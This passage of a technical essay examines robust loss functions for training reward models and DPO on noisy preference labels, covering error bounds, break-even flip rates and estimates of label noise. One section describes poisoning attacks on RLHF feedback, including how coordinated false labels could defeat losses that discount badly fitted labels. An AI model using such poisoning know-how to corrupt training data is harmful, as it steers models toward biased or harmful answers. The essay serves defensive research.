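Coverage matters so much because an attacker can concentrate all the allowed corruption on one question that the data barely covers, as in the earlier medical example.

For realistic numbers of features, the guarantee says very little. Treat each answer as a single action with d features, scaled as Mandal and colleagues require. Under uniform coverage the bound is then a constant times

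[(1 + √d)/ξ] · ε · exp(√log(1/ε)),

and ξ can't exceed 4/d. With 1,000 features and a constant of 1, the bound is larger than the worst possible loss unless fewer than about one comparison in 2,000 is corrupt.

Trimming also distorts the fit on clean data. The method takes ε as an input and always leaves out that share of the comparisons, so with no attacker it inflates the fitted weights, just as the filter that deletes the least probable labels does. This is consistent with the theorem, which only bounds the error by an amount that shrinks with the assumed ε, whether or not the data are corrupted.

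Nika and colleagues extend the analysis to several agents with different preferences. The bounds grow in proportion to the number of agents, and still scale nearly linearly with ε under uniform coverage and as √ε under a weaker condition. The researchers assume linear rewards partly because they know of no corruption-robust likelihood method beyond generalised linear models. A reward model with frozen features and a trainable last layer would satisfy this assumption, but developers usually train the whole network.

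### Which losses have faced an adversary?

The threat itself is not hypothetical. Nika and colleagues cite several studies of poisoned training data in RLHF and warn that malicious feedback can steer language models towards biased or harmful answers. The robust losses for preference data have faced much milder tests, mostly with random flips:

| Method | Wrong labels in the experiments |
|---|---|
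| Label smoothing, unbiased correction, DPO-PRO, Hölder-DPO | Random flips |
| PLC-DPO, ROPO, RE-PO | Random flips |
| PORT | Random flips, noisier labels on close pairs |
| Dr. DPO, GAPO | Random flips, flips by answer length |
| CleanRM | Flip rates that vary between examples |
| R³M | Noisier Bradley-Terry labels, a short-sighted annotator |
| Robust listwise loss | Swapped near-ties, a worse answer promoted to first place |

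None of these experiments tested an attacker who knew the loss and chose the labels that would damage it most. Moving a worse answer to first place comes closest, but it follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on how the loss will respond. Bukharin and colleagues allow arbitrary disturbances in their theory for R³M, but their guarantee applies equally well to the ordinary log loss.

The missing test matters most for losses that discount labels the model fits badly. An attacker can defeat these losses without extreme or isolated errors. If the false labels all support one simple rule, as the length-dependent flips did, the model may learn that rule early, and the loss will then discount the correct labels that contradict it.

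## How should one decide whether the protection is worth its cost?

To decide whether to use a robust loss, a developer needs to know how much precision it loses on clean data, measured in labels, and what share of labels must be wrong before it outperforms the log loss. Experiments can roughly estimate both. The share of wrong labels in the developer's own data is harder to estimate.

### The cost in labels

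A ratio of variances means little for a neural network, but a developer can define efficiency by any score that matters. The developer trains a model with the robust loss on all n clean comparisons and records its score, then trains models with the log loss on random subsets of different sizes to find the size n′ that gives the same score. The data-equivalent efficiency is n′/n. With 50,000 comparisons and an efficiency of 64%, n′ is 32,000, so using the robust loss is equivalent to losing 18,000 comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of an annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so those comparisons would cost $1,800 to $12,600.

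*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) similarly compares methods of ranking 100 items by how many comparisons they need. The Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform Swiss InfoGain, a tournament-style method of choosing which items to compare.

Whether the protection is worthwhile depends heavily on how we score the model. In the small linear model with a true weight of 1, label smoothing with c = 0.1 converges to a weight of 0.64 on clean data. If we score by the squared error of the weight, the log loss with roughly 25 comparisons does as well as the smoothed loss with any number. If we score by accuracy, smoothing does no harm, because both models order every pair correctly.

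Learning curves are also flat, which makes n′ hard to estimate precisely. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small reward models on labels from a much larger one, then used them to pick the best of many answers. The larger model's score for the chosen answers rose with the number of comparisons M roughly as a + b√(log M). On that curve, going from 32,000 to 50,000 comparisons gives only 7% of the full improvement between 600 and 300,000. A measurement error of 1% of the full improvement would change n′ by about 2,000 comparisons.

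### What held-out accuracy misses

Suppose the log loss estimates every margin with a standard error of 0.20. A loss with 64% efficiency then has a standard error of 0.25, and the two models order pairs wrongly this often:

| True margin | Log loss | 64% efficient loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.9% | 34.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 1 | below 0.001% | 0.003% |

The extra mistakes fall on close pairs, where uncorrupted labels split almost evenly and ranking a pair wrongly lowers accuracy only slightly. If true margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, held-out accuracy drops by about 0.1 percentage points. With 2,000 test pairs, the standard error of each model's accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points.

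Real reward models also make most of their mistakes on pairs they score as close. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on ordinary users' conversations, reports that accuracy on one benchmark rises to 87% when it excludes the half of the pairs with the smallest margins.

A loss can get the size of the margins wrong without changing accuracy, but the error does change the log loss on clean held-out labels. If the true margin is 1 and the model predicts 2, the average log loss rises from 0.58 to 0.66, close to the 0.69 of a model that treats every pair as a tie. A common calibration check would miss this error. *WildReward* converts margins to probabilities with σ(am + b), choosing a and b to fit the data, and then compares those probabilities with accuracy. If a robust loss has doubled every margin, a = 0.5 corrects them and the calibration looks perfect. A developer should therefore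 check the value of a, or use σ(m) without fitting.

Held-out pairs may also differ from what the policy ends up writing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead for this reason. When questions have known answers, a developer can check the reward against them during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged the correctness of all 25,600 answers in each run and found that the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Open-ended preferences have no answer key, so a developer has to pay for new judgments comparing the policies trained with the two losses.

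### The break-even flip rate

The break-even flip rate is the rate at which the robust loss and the ordinary loss do equally well. If the ordinary loss leads by A at a flip rate of ε₁ and trails by B at a higher rate ε₂, linear interpolation gives

ε₁ + (ε₂ − ε₁) · A/(A + B).

The DPO-PRO experiments of Kim and colleagues allow this calculation. On the public health task, DPO led by 19.7 points without flips and trailed by 18.9 at 30%, so the break-even rate is 0.3 × 19.7/38.6, or about 15%. On UltraFeedback, with a radius of 0.03 and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO led by 2.9 points at 30% and trailed by 2.0 at 60%, which gives about 48%. Other radii and the reward-model judge give different results:

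| Radius ρ | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Reward model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 41% | 26% and 50% |
| 0.03 | 48% | 22% and 38% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 40% |

Where the table lists two rates, DPO-PRO did better below the first and above the second. It makes no sense for protection against flips to help only when flips are rare or very common, so at least one of the two rates is probably due to noise.

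A break-even rate near 50% is weak evidence of protection. At a 50% flip rate, every training probability in this experiment is exactly one half, so both losses have their minimum at the starting model and should score the same. We would therefore expect a break-even rate near 50% even from a loss that never helps while most labels are correct.

The 15% figure is no more reliable. Scores on the health task rose oddly under flips, which suggests they could be off by 15 points. Changing DPO's lead on clean data by that much moves the figure to anywhere from 6% to 19%. The straight line is also a guess, because no one trained a model at a rate between 0 and 30%.

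*PLC-DPO* has a better design for this purpose because it tests flip rates of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30% and uses the same flipped labels for every method. Its averages for Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar, which cover only 0, 20 and 30%, imply a break-even rate of about 14% for Dr. DPO and 21% for RE-PO. On ORPO-mix, however, at all three rates Dr. DPO was slightly ahead of DPO and RE-PO was slightly behind it. So even a careful estimate from one dataset may not carry over to another, and I would not trust any of these numbers to within 10 percentage points.

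### How noisy are real labels?

The SelectiveRM researchers ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a classifier's confident predictions, on five public datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* lists the shares it flagged. Two other estimates are available for comparison.

| Dataset | Flagged by Cleanlab | Another estimate |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1% | |
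| HelpSteer | 4% | |
| UltraFeedback | 6% | 23% (contradicted by Skywork-Reward-V2) |
| HH-RLHF | 39% | about 25% (Hölder-DPO) |
| SHP | 48% | |

The Cleanlab figures for HH-RLHF and SHP can't be random flip rates. If a share ε of the test labels is flipped at random, no model can agree with more than 1 − ε of them. A 39% flip rate would limit agreement to 61%, but the models that Cho and colleagues trained on HH agreed with 63–67% of its test labels. By the same reasoning, any developer can conclude that the random flip rate is at most 1 minus the best held-out accuracy. For HH that limit is about 33%, which is consistent with the 25% that Fujisawa and colleagues estimated.

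Much of the gap between datasets probably comes from differences in the labels that were checked. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have ratings of single answers, which the researchers reduced to good or bad. HH has only comparisons. Its 321,600 samples are twice the number of pairs in its training set, so each winning answer seems to have been labeled good and each losing answer bad. A mediocre answer that rightly beat a terrible one would then look like a bad answer mislabeled as good.

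Honest disagreement raises every estimate of this kind, because a minority judgment also conflicts with a confident prediction. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. If the share is close to 30%, error explains disagreement in under 7.5% of all examples. This count misses errors that all annotators share. Some errors can be found without a model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) counts a record as an error if the chosen answer has a lower grade than the rejected one.

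A developer can separate flips from disagreement by paying two careful annotators to relabel a random sample of pairs independently. Let A₂ be the rate at which they agree with each other, and A₁ the rate at which the original label agrees with one of them. If the original annotators had the same preferences but a share ε of their labels was flipped at random, then A₁ = A₂ − ε(2A₂ − 1), so

ε = (A₂ − A₁)/(2A₂ − 1).

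Suppose the careful annotators agree with each other on 70% of pairs and the original labels match theirs on 66%. The flip rate is then 0.04/0.40, or 10%, whereas counting every mismatch as an error would give 34%. The method needs a fairly large sample, about 3,200 pairs in this example for a standard error of 2 percentage points.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that flip rates of 5 to 20% cover most real annotation noise. That range is below every UltraFeedback break-even rate in the table above, but it includes the health task's break-even rate of 15%. The guide suggests the range for setting the flip rate that the unbiased correction assumes. The upper half is risky if the labels are clean, because in the small linear model that loss had no finite minimum once the assumed rate passed 10.3%.

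### Choosing the tuning constant

Statisticians have methods for choosing how robust an estimator should be. For the density power divergence, Ghosh and Basu recommend α = 0.5 as a reasonable default. *Generalized Wald-type Tests based on Minimum Density Power Divergence Estimators* (2014) instead chooses α from the data, using an approach by Warwick and Jones with the fit at 0.5 as a pilot. For each candidate α, the bias is estimated as the distance between that fit and the pilot fit. The chosen α is the one with the smallest sum of squared bias and estimated variance. This gave 0.19 for a dataset on telephone faults and 0.57 for Darwin's measurements of plants.

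With random label flips, the pilot is about as biased as the fits it is used to evaluate. In the small linear model with 10% flips, the fitted weight is 0.64 for the log loss and 0.65 at α = 0.5, so the procedure would estimate a bias of about 0.01 when the true bias is 0.36. It would then choose a small α, which is sensible because a larger one barely helps, but that choice is not evidence that the data are clean.

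Other classical criteria don't transfer either. *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence* (Sugasawa and Yonekura, 2021) proposes one that requires derivatives with respect to the observations, which don't exist for a label with two possible values. Comparing how well each setting explains the data is also doubtful because, as *Adaptation of the Tuning Parameter in General Bayesian Inference with Robust Divergence* (2021) points out, the quantity that replaces the likelihood is not a probability density of the data.

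Methods for preference data mostly use a default or an estimated flip rate to set the level of protection. Fujisawa and colleagues keep γ at 2 and leave automatic tuning to future work. SelectiveRM leaves out the share of labels that Cleanlab flags, a rule that would discard 39% of HH.

Validation on held-out labels works only if those labels are reliable. At a true margin of 3 and a flip rate of 10%, the log loss on equally noisy validation labels is lowest at a margin of 1.83, so a model that correctly recovered 3 would score worse than one trained with the ordinary loss. Accuracy on noisy labels still ranks models correctly under random flips, but it ignores the size of the margins.

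Even a small verified set helps with this. For one baseline, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* draws 256 pairs from across a summarisation dataset's topics and reverses a label only if three language models all judge it wrong. With 256 reliable labels and true margins of 1, a model that doubles every margin has a log loss about three standard errors too high, so a developer would probably notice. The same set measures accuracy only to within about 3 points, which is too coarse to choose between losses that differ by one point. The three judging models may also share a bias, such as favouring long answers.

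### Buying labels instead

The money spent on the comparisons a robust loss wastes could instead pay for several labels per pair. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compare two ways of using m labels per item in a linear model. Training on all the labels recovers the right weights, with a variance that falls like 1/m. Training on the majority vote inflates the weights by roughly √m, and the variance of their direction falls only like 1/√m. When the assumed model of the annotators is wrong, however, the majority vote does better, because its variance still falls like 1/√m while extra labels per item no longer improve the rate for training on all the labels.

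A majority vote is therefore a robust method that loses information on clean data. For a near-tie, the majority of three labels keeps 75% of the information in the separate votes. As the number of labels grows, this share approaches 2/π, or 64%, which is the efficiency of the median. For a pair with a margin of 3, the majority of three keeps only 17%. In return, voting removes many random mistakes on clear-cut pairs. If everyone agrees on the better answer and a tenth of the labels are flipped, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. However, voting also turns a genuine 70% preference into 78%.

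Keeping the individual votes avoids that distortion, and some public datasets include them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) prepares four datasets with several annotations per comparison and trains Bradley-Terry models on both vote shares and majority labels. But if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the developer uses every vote, three labels on one pair add no more precision than one label on each of three similar pairs, and the new pairs cover more prompts. Repeated labels are worth buying mainly to measure disagreement or find unreliable annotators.

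More comparisons can make up for the precision lost to random flips. At a flip rate of 10%, near-ties need 56% more labels, the same increase that a robust loss with 64% efficiency needs on clean data. But more data does not correct the shrinkage of the margins.

Aouad and colleagues tested how much adding data helps when many labels favour the weaker answer. They drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them contradicted the larger reward model's scores. With the ordinary log loss, performance still grew roughly as √(log M). The fit was slightly looser than with noiseless labels (R² of 0.95 instead of 0.99 for the smallest model), and the researchers suspect that more samples are needed to average out the noise. These reversals represent honest disagreement and are concentrated on close pairs. The result is good evidence that a developer needn't switch to a robust loss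 just because a third of the labels look wrong. It doesn't show that performance would hold up as well if a third of the labels were flipped at random or in one direction.

More real data can also stop helping. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small initial set brought almost no improvement, while pairs that people and models had checked brought steady gains.
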